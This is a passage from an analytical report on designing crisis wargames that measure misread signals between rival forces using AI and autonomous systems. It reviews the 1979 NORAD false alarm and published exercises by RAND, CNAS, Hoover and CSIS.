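| 10:36 | The captain returned the guns to rest as reassurance | The vessel's software recorded no change | The operator noticed nothing | No answer |
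| 10:44 | Nothing; the data link had failed | The vessel headed for its preset meeting point | The minister thought the rival had made a concession | 60% |

Without such a log, organisers see only that a crisis worsened. Two plays might both end with the frigate firing on the withdrawing vessel. In one, the captain believed the vessel was about to attack. In the other, she knew it was leaving and decided to sink it while she could. The second play contains no misreading, and neither a better display nor a hotline would have changed its outcome.

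The sender has to record what a signal is meant to convey before the receiver responds. If the vessel's operator writes his entry after the frigate has opened fire, he may remember a vague manoeuvre as a clear gesture of peace. People in the same cell may also disagree about what they meant, for example if one official wanted to reassure the rival and another wanted to save fuel. They should log that disagreement, because a signal is likely to confuse the other side if its senders don't agree on its meaning.

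The log needs to record both the signals each side sent and the signals each side thought it received. Observers who start only from what was sent will miss the minister's imaginary concession at 10:44, and those who start only from what the receivers noticed will miss the captain's gesture at 10:36. One solution is to ask each cell at regular intervals, "What do you think the other side has tried to tell you since the last report?" This is better than asking what the vessel's turn meant, because players would then learn that the turn was important.

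Asking people how sure they are takes a few seconds and can change the diagnosis. A captain who is 55 per cent sure of an attack may wait for a telephone call, while one who is 95 per cent sure probably won't. Organisers can also compare how confident people are when they are right and when they are wrong. If there is no difference, crews can't use their own doubt to judge when to check, so telling them to "verify if in doubt" will not help.

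The questions disturb the game, because a captain who has to explain her interpretation every ten minutes may think more carefully than she would at sea. Observers can reduce the problem by using reports she would make anyway and recording what she says to her crew. They can also run a few plays with no questions until the end, to see whether players behave differently.

### Debrief both sides against the record

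The debrief starts with the two sides in separate rooms, where each player writes a short account of what happened and what the other side wanted before anyone learns the truth. The two sides then meet, and the controllers go through the log signal by signal, beginning with the sender's entry. Where the sender's and receiver's entries disagree, the controllers ask the receiver what evidence led to the conclusion and what would have changed it. They ask the sender whether a clearer signal was available and, if so, why the cell didn't choose it.

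The UK Ministry of Defence recommends keeping a log of lessons that all participants can use throughout the game, since people forget their observations by the end. In an exercise about misreading, the organisers should keep a separate log for each cell until the debrief. A shared log would let the captain read that the operator ashore was having trouble with his data link.

After the debrief, the organisers can publish the scenario, the rules and an anonymised log. The Hoover Institution keeps a public archive of wargame designs and data so that other researchers can evaluate and repeat the games. A log with standard columns would also let researchers compare misreading rates across exercises, which they can't do with narrative reports.

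### Who or what plays the machine?

Organisers can represent the software with a rule card, a dice table or a hidden person, or they can use real software. Their choice determines what they can discover from the exercise.

Players learn what the machine can do from a *rule card*. In the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, players acting as senior US officials learned of a new AI-enabled system for defending a group of warships. It had passed its tests but had never been used in a crisis. It could fire on its own or leave the final decision to a person, and full autonomy improved its combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent. The players had to recommend whether the president should authorise it. A card like this can show how officials weigh a claimed advantage against the risk of escalation. The briefing assigns only US roles, so it does not test how a Chinese commander would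 interpret their choice.

Controllers can use a *dice table* to decide what the simulated classifier does. If they roll a 20-sided die each time the vessel turns, and a 1 or 2 produces a false label, the classifier has an error rate of 10 per cent. They can raise the rate to 20 per cent by making a 3 or 4 produce a false label too. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, and it lets organisers test how accurate a classifier must be before crews stop catching its mistakes.

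For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, including weaknesses such as vulnerability to jamming, in a battle between US and Russian companies. Participants played one baseline game and one with AI. The remotely operated vehicles proved easy to exploit, which partly reflects the designers' rules. The players' habit of sending robotic vehicles forward as bait is more informative, because it was their own response to those rules. With only one game of each type, though, the differences could also come from luck or practice.

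A table contains only the errors its author thought of. Dice also make each error independent of the others, while real software tends to repeat its errors. If a classifier mistakes one sharp turn for an attack, it will probably mistake the next one too. A better table makes the chance of error depend on the vessel's speed, heading and distance, preferably based on tests of the actual software.

A *hidden person* can play the machine by typing its labels and recommendations from another room. Researchers who study how people use computers call this a Wizard of Oz test. It suits software that does not exist yet or that has to answer free-form questions. When the captain asks why the system has changed its label for the vessel, the hidden person can type a plausible, confident explanation, and observers can see whether it makes her less careful.

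But the person playing the machine may understand a gesture that the software would miss. The organisers can limit this by showing the hidden player only the measurements that the machine would receive, and by fixing how long each answer takes. They can also have a second person label some of the same tracks independently. If the two often disagree, the machine that the captains face depends on who is playing it. Even when the imitation is disciplined, the exercise measures how people respond to imitation software, not how often the real product would fail. The organisers should tell players about the deception in the debrief.

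*Real software* can make mistakes nobody anticipated, and crews can use the display they would have at sea. Only this method of the three can measure the classifier's own misreading rate, but the result applies only to the version tested and the sensor data the organisers fed it. A software update may change the rate. The rival's software is usually secret, so the organisers must represent it by another method or assume that it resembles their own.

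Repeating the game doesn't remove a fault built into the software. A War on the Rocks article compares running one language model many times to weighing meat repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The readings agree, but they are all wrong in the same direction. To detect the bias, organisers need a different model or an outside standard, such as known vessel identities.

A good classifier may also make no mistakes during the game. Suppose it mislabels one contact in a thousand and each of 24 plays includes one label. The chance of seeing any error is then about 2.4 per cent. The organisers would do better to run the software alone on thousands of recorded or simulated tracks and collect its mistakes. They can then plant those mistakes in a game with human players, using a table or a hidden person to deliver them.

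### A worked example with 24 plays

In an invented exercise, an uncrewed aircraft has been circling near a rival's island. The government that owns it orders it to withdraw to show restraint. The organisers play the encounter 24 times with different groups. The rival's software labels the aircraft's movement, an operator reports it, and a group of leaders decides what it means.

The software correctly classifies the move as a withdrawal in 21 plays. Operators report it correctly in 18 of those 21, and leaders interpret it as restraint in 9 of those 18.

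| Link | Correct signals arriving | Correct signals leaving | Misreading rate | Signals surviving overall if this link made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 24 | 21 | 3/24 = 12.5% | 42.9% |
| Operators | 21 | 18 | 3/21 = 14.3% | 43.8% |
| Leaders | 18 | 9 | 9/18 = 50% | 75% |

The signal survives in 9 of 24 plays, or 37.5 per cent. Multiplying the success rates gives the same answer (0.875 × 0.857 × 0.5 = 0.375). This assumes that nobody later recovered the six signals that the software and the operators lost.

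The leaders' link is the first candidate for repair, as the last column shows. Perfect software would raise the survival rate only to 42.9 per cent, because half of the signals reaching the leaders would still fail. If the leaders made no errors, the rate would double to 75 per cent. These projections assume that repairing one link leaves the others unchanged. The leaders' 50 per cent failure rate is also a rough estimate, because only 18 signals reached them.

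According to the log, the classifier lost three of the 15 signals that failed. An organiser who counted only the outcomes would not know this, and might recommend a better classifier because the game was about AI.

It can also suggest what kind of repair to try. Suppose six of the nine mistaken groups of leaders thought the aircraft had lost its data link, and three thought it was making room for a missile strike. A radio message announcing the withdrawal might correct the six, because it would show that somebody had ordered the move. The other three might dismiss the message as part of the deception. They would need something harder to fake, such as the withdrawal of the ships that would carry out the strike.

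Two further sets of plays would test the diagnosis. In one, a crewed aircraft makes the same withdrawal. If leaders misread 8 of 18 correct reports, suspicion of the rival probably causes most of the problem, and the absence of a pilot adds little. If they misread only 2 of 18, something about the uncrewed aircraft is misleading leaders.

In the other set, the aircraft withdraws to prepare for an attack. If the leaders again choose "restraint" half the time, they cannot tell reassurance from danger, and their nine correct answers in the original plays may have been guesses. A briefing that urges them to assume good intentions would raise their score on the first set and lower it on this one.

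### When people or computers take exercise data for real

Realistic exercises produce realistic false information, which US warning systems have displayed as real. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet missile attack was being tested on the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian organisation that watches for such attacks. The simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's live warning display and on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based nuclear missiles.

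Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at the other two centres had noticed that the picture made no sense. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officials concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

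By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation had caused ten fighters to take off, along with the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski had been a minute from calling Carter when he learned of the mistake. Gates's account is second-hand, based on what Brzezinski told him.

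The incident led to a diplomatic misunderstanding. Newspapers reported that nobody had considered the warning urgent enough to notify top officials, although Brzezinski had received the telephone call. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that US leaders had not known about it. The American reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

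Early press accounts blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, a story that still circulates. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the software was already being tested and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, wrote that later tests had not reproduced the fault and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

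Brown told Carter that the risk of a repeat "has been eliminated" because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) records that NORAD also built a separate facility for developing and testing software, away from the operational centre. Physical separation is safer because it does not depend on somebody remembering to give a warning.

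Two events in the months after Brown's memorandum show why a rule was not enough. *False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) reports that on 5 March 1980 a test of a new radar site produced one simulated target that the system matched to a real one. The site was not yet in service, so the error did not count as a valid warning. In June, a faulty circuit in a NORAD communications computer sent out false reports of missile launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how NORAD tried to find the fault three days later by running the system in the same configuration. The false reports went out again, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week. The cause was broken equipment rather than an exercise, but a test on the live system had once more set off a response by real forces.

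Exercise messages can be structured so that operational systems cannot process them as real reports. NORAD made a similar change to the messages it used to check its communication lines. It had constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When a faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos, the routine check became a report of an attack. NORAD then changed the format so that the check contained only the status of the line, and a single wrong digit could no longer make it look like a warning.

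An AI summary can drop the label that marks an event as part of an exercise, just as it can drop a caveat. The US Army reported in October 2026 that its III Armored Corps had tried out AI planning tools with British and Polish partners, and NATO had used an AI-enabled system the month before to write exercise material. Neither reported a case in which an exercise affected real operations. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how this could happen. An AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, so the officer at the end has three consistent documents that are all based on the same fictional strike.

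In 1979 the officers could check NORAD's display against satellites and radars that had not received the test data. The officer with the three documents would have to trace the claim back to a sensor, which is difficult if the summaries have removed the reference to it.

The commentary's proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they work in a large exercise. A record of a fictional event's origin should stay attached to it through every summary, export and transfer between countries. AI tools used in training should have access rights that expire and do not let them give orders to real units. Writing "exercise only" in a model's instructions is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may not follow the instruction and the next system may never receive it.

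Organisers can test these barriers the same way they test a signal. They can remove a label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected copy of an operational system. The log would record which system stopped the false report, whether anyone saw it and what they believed.

They also have to decide what an operational system should do with a report that has no label. If the system assumes the report is real, it will treat an exercise report that has lost its label as a real warning, but if it assumes the report belongs to an exercise, it may discard a warning of a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry in 1980, when they asked whether officers who were good at recognising false data could have handled a real attack that began with false data. The safest course is probably to show the unlabelled report to an officer as unverified and withhold any automatic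 response until an independent sensor confirms it. An exercise should measure how many minutes this check takes and compare that with the time a real warning would allow.

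## What have games with human players found?

Four published exercises have put human players in an interstate crisis involving AI. Three set the United States against China in East Asia, and the fourth uses invented countries. In one game, players used automation to show resolve. In another, they struck harder when they did not know how much their rival relied on AI. The exercises were designed to answer different questions, though, and none was meant to count misreadings.

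### Autonomy as a show of resolve

RAND's 2020 wargame was set in a future in which China dominated its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous systems. According to *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with the study's first author, Yuna Wong, the question behind the game was whether machines that speed up decisions can also speed up escalation. In this game they did, and Wong says they escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

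RAND lists what it learned from the game separately from what the researchers concluded about deterrence in general. The two lists are easy to confuse because both mention inadvertent escalation.

| Subject | Observation from the game | The researchers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy settings | Players changed them to signal resolve and commitment | Different mixes of people and machines could change how a conflict escalates |
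| Speed | The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation | Widespread use of such systems could lead to inadvertent escalation and unstable crises |
| Crewed and uncrewed forces | Crewed systems may deter better, but replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment | Uncrewed systems could affect how well the United States reassures its allies |
| Understanding of signals | None listed | Machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially of de-escalation |

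RAND lists no episode in which a player tried and failed to reassure a rival's machine. Such an episode would have been evidence for the forecast in the last row.

A navy can show resolve by making its weapons more autonomous, because it gives up the choice of whether to fire. Suppose it announces that its uncrewed vessels will now fire on any warship that comes within a mile, without asking an officer. The rival can no longer hope that an officer will lose his nerve. But no officer can catch a mistake either, so the vessels would also fire on a frigate that drifted within a mile because its rudder was broken.

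Two of RAND's observations may be connected. Players made their threats more believable by removing a pause for thought, and the speed of their systems may then have escalated the conflict further than they intended. RAND reports them separately, so the connection is only a hypothesis. A repeated game could test it by letting half the groups change their systems' settings while the other half keep a human in the loop throughout.

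A vessel's autonomy setting is also easier to communicate in a game than at sea, because an umpire can tell the other side what it is. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart's study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, rivals could readily verify an uncrewed vessel's position, speed, markings and lights, but probably not its autonomy setting or what it would do if another ship came too close. A navy could therefore announce a frightening setting without ever switching it on, and a rival could dismiss a truthful announcement as a bluff.

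The seemingly contradictory observations about crewed and uncrewed forces may concern different audiences. A rival that attacks a crewed ship kills sailors and can expect their country to respond, so it has a strong reason to hold back. An ally may care more about whether ships arrive at all. If so, a fleet of uncrewed vessels could reassure Japan but fail to deter China, and the organizers of an exercise would have to ask both sides what they thought the fleet meant.

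These findings come from one wargame, so they cannot show how often machine speed leads to escalation. The machines' behaviour is also weaker evidence than the players' choices, because the organisers' rules or umpires determine it.

### When a machine is lost and when a person dies

Wong's team wondered whether future wars might just be robots destroying each other while nobody noticed or cared. In the game, the fighting eventually killed people. "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature," says Wong, who describes what followed as a different game. The players treated human deaths as a threshold, which is useful to know because states rarely announce their thresholds.

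Strategists often picture a crisis as a ladder rising from protests through harassment and limited strikes to general war. CNAS builds on the same difference between people and machines to suggest that uncrewed systems can add a stabilising "half-rung", because a government that wants to do more than protest can shoot down a drone without killing a pilot.

Two real collisions show how the stakes differ between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In 2001, a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China detained its crew. In March 2023, a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The drone crashed, but it had no crew, so the United States and Russia had much less to settle than the United States and China did in 2001.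 Neither incident led to war, so they can't show that losing a drone is safer.

Attacking an uncrewed system is useful as a half-rung on the escalation ladder only if both sides consider it a minor step. CNAS lists a state's reaction to losing an uncrewed system among the things a rival cannot readily verify, because the reaction depends on the state's real intentions, which may change. Suppose a frigate shoots down a surveillance drone as a mild rebuke. The drone may have been its owner's only means of seeing the frigate. An attacker would have good reason to destroy it first, so the owner may conclude that a missile attack is coming.

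The drone's owner would also have reason to act quickly. According to CNAS, naval warfare with missiles favours the side that attacks effectively first, and a smaller navy that surprises a larger one can become the stronger within minutes. A captain who waits for an explanation of the drone's loss could lose the ship. A deliberate, limited act could then cause the inadvertent escalation that the half-rung was supposed to avoid.

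Shugart, a retired submarine commander, developed a tabletop exercise on these encounters with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, which was set six years in the future. China pushes into waters and airspace it disputes with the Philippines, and the United States sends a carrier group to support its ally. Both China and the United States have deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft.

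The exercise examined whether confidence-building measures, agreed or declared practices that prevent misunderstanding between armed forces, would help in such a crisis. Existing rules fit uncrewed systems badly because some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping human lookouts on duty at all times, and others cover only ships and aircraft with crews. Shugart prepared several alternatives, ranging from a unilateral US statement to extensive negotiations with China.

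The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to join, or joined and then broke them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vessels to follow such rules anyway. Predictable American vessels would also not add to the confusion if Chinese vessels behaved erratically.

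CNAS is less hopeful about the measures in the worst moments of a crisis, when one or both sides may set them aside because uncrewed systems are so useful as a half-rung on the escalation ladder. The measures are supposed to protect drones and make encounters with them routine, but drones serve as a half-rung only if governments feel free to attack them.

The participants' conclusion is a judgment about policy, and it could be wrong despite their experience. To test whether the measures reduce misreading, organisers could give only half the groups a standard signal for "I have lost contact with my operator", then count how many captains in each half mistake a lost link for a manoeuvre. Repeating the count late in the crisis would also be useful, because CNAS expects the rules to matter less then.

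### Choosing a setting for an untested weapon

The Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait game, the largest of the four, is about how an AI-enabled weapon affects escalation between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government, who played in 48 teams. It also compares these teams with language models.

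In the Hoover Institution's briefing, the crisis builds over several months of 2026. The United States announces a package of missiles and artillery for Taiwan, which would bring up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers to the island. China holds exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and an American carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait. Vessels of China's maritime militia, which operates alongside its navy and coast guard, manoeuvre dangerously close to the American ships.

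An American destroyer then develops a mechanical fault and tries to return to port past the Chinese vessels. The militia respond with more dangerous manoeuvres. When a helicopter brings extra security personnel to the destroyer, militia members fire at it with light weapons. They cause no casualties or damage, and the American commander decides not to fire back.

In the script, a damaged ship is trying to go home, and the militia behave as if it were challenging them. They may have misunderstood its movement, or understood it and decided to harass a ship in trouble. The game can't show which, because nobody in the briefing plays the militia.

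The commander then asks for permission to use the new AI defence system. The briefing gives the teams strong reasons to agree. Crews are overworked, crewed defences are too slow for the number of threats, and commanders are struggling to interpret the rules of engagement. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation with China.

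The organisers randomly gave each team one of four descriptions of the weapon and its crew, combining high or low accuracy with high or low crew training. Teams then recommended rules of engagement. They could let the system work fully automatically, use it only for targeting or leave it off. They could also have ships fire at Chinese vessels, hold fire unless attacked or wait for the president's approval.

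Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. This is surprising, because precision and testing did matter to Lushenko's war college officers and to the West Point cadets. The teams may have cared more about how badly they needed the system than about how well it worked, because small boats were crowding the carrier and the president had put American lives first.

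The sample may also have been too small to detect a real effect. If the 48 teams split evenly, 24 heard that the weapon was accurate and 24 heard that it was less so. If half of the low-accuracy teams chose a particular option, nearly 90 per cent of the high-accuracy teams would have to choose it for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect of accuracy or training, but a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

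In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a version from the Chinese side, as a vice chair of the commission that oversees China's armed forces. His team considered using a system that could choose a response faster than any person and might save ships from an imminent attack. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, the team decided to use it but keep a human in the loop.

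An accuracy of 95 per cent can sound safer than it is. If a system has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging each contact, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 contacts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In a strait full of small boats, the system might assess 20 contacts in very little time. Players who do not make this calculation may regard both high and low accuracy as good enough, which would be another reason for the lack of a measured effect. Organisers could test this by telling half the teams the expected number of errors per day instead of a percentage.

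Keating's team soon learned that it had not been cautious enough. In the game that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the misfire is scripted. The president uses the weapon whatever the team recommends, and it causes casualties among the Chinese militia. Every team has to deal with an accident, so the game can't show whether a more cautious setting would have prevented one.

Before the teams planned their response, the organisers told them that the weapon had not performed as intended. They also gave them one of two descriptions of China, chosen at random: that it was trying to escalate, or that it was trying to preserve the status quo. This description changed what the teams recommended, but what they had heard about the reliability of their own weapon made no detectable difference.

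The game tells the American players what happened and what China wants. In a real crisis, the Chinese government would have to decide whether the shooting was an accident, and the American government would have to infer Chinese intentions from what China did next. The game is useful for measuring how leaders handle an accident caused by their own machine when they know the truth, but it doesn't test the most likely misreading, which is the Chinese government's.

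A version of the game that linked two teams could measure that misreading. One team would play the Americans and write an explanation of the misfire. The other, playing the Chinese leadership, would receive the explanation along with reports of the casualties and estimate the probability that the shooting was deliberate. In some games the organisers would make it deliberate, so that the Chinese team could not do well by believing every explanation. Most participants would probably still bring an American perspective to the Chinese role, since Lamparth and colleagues say their sample leaned towards that perspective.

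### Signalling to a rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS divided 29 players between two tabletop exercises about the invented countries Green, Purple and Orange. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons. Orange is Green's treaty ally and has a maritime dispute with Purple. All the players represented Green, and the organisers decided Purple's moves in advance, a format that wargamers call "1.5-sided". Using invented countries reduces the influence of players' existing views of China or Russia, but probably doesn't remove it.

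Players were randomly assigned to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups had the same forces and objectives and faced the same moves by Purple. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capability, which was about equal to Green's. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple's government used it.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options each of four types (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), ranked from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most escalatory). The two groups did not differ significantly in the types of response they chose or in their average severity. Most players combined several types, and nobody chose only military options.

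Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level 10 times, compared with 4 times for players who did not know. They chose level 3 in 36 per cent of their responses, compared with 60 per cent for the other group. CSIS explains that players who knew about the AI expected Purple's AI-enabled networks to detect weak signals, while the others used stronger signals to test Purple's capabilities and resolve.

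This suggests that people adjust the strength of a signal to what they think the receiving machine can detect. If they underestimate the machine, they will send a more forceful signal than necessary, which is easier to notice but also easier to mistake for the start of an attack. The evidence is weak. The percentages imply about 39 responses in each group, or 13 players with three choices each, which leaves three of the 29 players unaccounted for. Average severity also did not differ, so the contrast between two particular levels could easily be chance.

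Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the area, and both worried about how Purple's warning software would interpret them. Some players feared the software could not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They decided the information was worth the risk. Players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI also proposed moving ships and aircraft away from Purple, using a third party to mediate, and making more diplomatic contacts so that people could check the algorithms' conclusions.

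One reason for optimism, according to CSIS, is that software trained on past deployments should treat increased surveillance as routine, because governments often increase it without going to war. This holds only if the training data resemble history, and developers who train warning software on simulated attacks could make those attacks as common as they liked. It also depends on the alarm threshold. A government that fears missing a real attack may want an alarm when the estimated probability of one reaches 2 per cent, and extra surveillance during a crisis might raise the estimate that far.

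In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at military bases in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and 4 advisers from Green. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to hit, such as sensors, communications, decision-making or weapons. The groups' choices again did not differ significantly, but they argued differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed confusing the software that advised Purple's leaders, which might slow the crisis. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who did not know about the AI preferred to attack weapons, because the damage would be a quick and visible signal.

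Some of them warned that if Green attacked Purple's communications, Purple's software would stop receiving new information and might give its leaders worse or outdated advice. The attack would also make it harder for Green to reassure those leaders. If Green cut Purple's networks at noon and withdrew its bombers at one o'clock, Purple's computers might still show the bombers approaching.

Purple escalated much further in the third round, striking early-warning radars, satellites, ports and airfields and threatening to use nuclear weapons. CSIS found its only statistically significant difference in this round, between players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not. Those who knew chose limited strikes and spoke of signalling to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms, to keep a way out open. Those who did not know chose a stronger conventional attack. They called this "escalating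 to de-escalate", meaning that the attack might persuade Purple to stop. The two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

The finding is plausible, because a government that cannot predict how a rival's system will react may prefer to destroy the rival's forces while it can. But CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would look significant at the 5 per cent level. The players also discussed their options together before choosing, so one persuasive person could have influenced everyone in the room. More separate discussion groups would therefore provide better evidence than more players in the same rooms.

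CSIS goes too far when it says the results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in how much they knew about it, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of that information than about the danger of AI. The game had no version in which Purple lacked AI, a comparison that CSIS recommends for future research. Purple's script also had it escalate whatever Green did, so restraint could not have calmed the crisis.

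### Where the results agree and conflict

| Exercise | Sides and players | What differed between groups or options | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | China against the United States, Japan and South Korea; one wargame | Players chose their own autonomy settings | Players used the settings to show resolve, and machine speed led to inadvertent escalation | A single game cannot show how often this happens |
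| CNAS and Hoover, 2024 | The United States and China in a crisis over the Philippines; a group of experts | Alternative confidence-building measures | Participants favoured adopting measures even without China | The conclusion rests on expert judgment |
| Hoover Taiwan Strait game, as Lamparth and colleagues report it | US officials against a scripted China; 214 players in 48 teams | Weapon accuracy, crew training and China's posture | Only China's posture had a significant effect | Players learn the cause of the accident and China's aims from the organisers |
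| CSIS, 2023 | Green against a scripted Purple; 29 players | Whether players knew the extent of Purple's AI | Players who did not know chose stronger conventional attacks in the last round | Few players, and no version without AI |

The sharpest disagreement is between RAND, in whose game machines made the conflict worse, and CSIS, which says AI poses no risks by itself. The games used AI at different levels, which explains most of the disagreement. In RAND's game, autonomous systems acted in the field faster than people could manage. In the CSIS game, AI was part of Purple's bureaucracy, and experienced people met to debate every Green response. CSIS argues that no senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That may well be true, but it would not have helped RAND's players, who lost control at a lower level.

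Keating's team kept a person in charge because it feared a mistake, while RAND's players changed their settings to impress a rival. The Hoover game could connect the two, because senior officials in it decide what a weapon at sea may do. Both motives could operate in the same crisis. An admiral might want the cautious setting for safety, while a minister wants the rival to think the ships are on automatic.

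RAND and CNAS appear to disagree about uncrewed forces. RAND's game suggested that crewed systems deter better, while CNAS calls uncrewed ones stabilising. Both conclusions can be true because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crewed vessel or aircraft. A rival will hesitate less before attacking a drone, which makes it a weak deterrent, but the owner will be under less pressure to retaliate. A navy that replaces crewed patrols with drones might therefore see more incidents but fewer serious ones. None of the four games tested this trade-off, which would require two versions of the same crisis, one with crewed forces and one with uncrewed forces.

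The most consistent finding across the games is the value of knowing something about the rival's machines. RAND's players thought autonomy settings were worth communicating. CSIS players who lacked information wanted a mutual understanding of each side's AI, and later attacked harder. The CNAS participants wanted the United States to announce how its vessels would behave. But the CSIS players who received an estimate of the rival's AI got it from the organisers, who had no reason to deceive them. A real government would have to rely on spies or on the rival's own statements, and wrong information could be more dangerous than none. Organisers could test this by adding a third group with a confident but false estimate of the rival's AI.

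### How close the games came to measuring a misreading

The Hoover and CSIS games could provide only the sender's half of a signal log, because the rivals follow a script and nobody on the other side interprets the players' signals. For example, when a CSIS player sent Purple a mild diplomatic message, the researchers learned how mild it was but not how Purple interpreted it.

In the first round of the CSIS game, players who knew about Purple's AI disagreed over whether its actions were hostile, although they agreed that Purple was signalling its objection to Green's activities in the region. By the third round, everyone considered Purple hostile. If the organisers had recorded what each Purple move was meant to communicate, they could have measured how often players misread the moves, with almost no extra work.

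RAND's game and the CNAS exercise examined a wider range of behaviour, and their published findings are about escalation and policy. A statement such as "machine speed led to inadvertent escalation" could describe several different failures. The players might have misunderstood their own systems, the rival might have mistaken an automatic response for one ordered by senior leaders, or everyone might have understood events correctly but lacked the time to stop them.

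Newer exercises have addressed the subject indirectly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council and faced a cyberattack carried out by AI. Their recommendations depended on whom they blamed. Leaders have to decide whether any government was behind an attack before they can ask what it was meant to tell them. If the AI acted for nobody, there is no one to threaten with retaliation, and a strike on the suspected state could start a war over a message that state never sent. Organisers could record whom each team suspects and how sure it is, then compare both with the script.

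An Atlantic Council account of Aquatic Tiger, a 2026 wargame about AI-controlled underwater vehicles near Taiwan, focuses on their use in combat. It covers how the United States, Taiwan and their allies should organise such vehicles, whether industry could build enough of them cheaply, how they would work alongside other forces and how China might counter them. In a crisis short of war, the vehicles' intentions would be hard to read. A surface vessel can signal by turning away, showing lights or returning its guns to rest, while a submerged one mostly signals only its presence, when it is detected. A Chinese commander who detected one near a port would have to decide whether it was watching, waiting for orders or about to attack, and an exercise could record that decision before revealing what the vehicle was doing.

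## What do computer simulations and language-model players add?

Computers can simulate a crisis at the speed of automated weapons, and can repeat it more often than people, who can play it a few dozen times at most. Researchers use them to see how automated systems react to each other, to study language models that may advise military staffs, and to run many versions of a scenario before choosing which ones people should play. A simulation that works for one of these purposes may not work for the others. For example, researchers would learn little about how two air-defence programs would interact from a language model that plays a convincing president.

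### How two sound rules can start a fight

Suppose the frigate and the uncrewed vessel are both armed and both set to respond automatically. Their navies rank hostile moves in the same order: coming closer (step 1), aiming a targeting radar (2), jamming (3), firing warning shots (4) and firing to hit (5). Each navy has also given its system the same rule: answer the other side's last move with one a step higher. The rule looks sensible because it shows a rival that pressure will do it more harm than good. In a test against a target that does nothing further, the system makes one measured reply and stops.

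Then the vessel swerves to avoid a fishing boat.

| Seconds after the swerve | Move | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vessel comes closer to the frigate | 1 |
| 3 | The frigate aims its targeting radar | 2 |
| 6 | The vessel jams the radar | 3 |
| 9 | The frigate fires warning shots | 4 |
| 12 | The vessel fires to hit | 5 |

Neither system malfunctioned. The only misreading came at the start, when the frigate's software treated the swerve as pressure. An engineer who inspected either program alone would find nothing wrong, because the fault comes from how the two programs interact.

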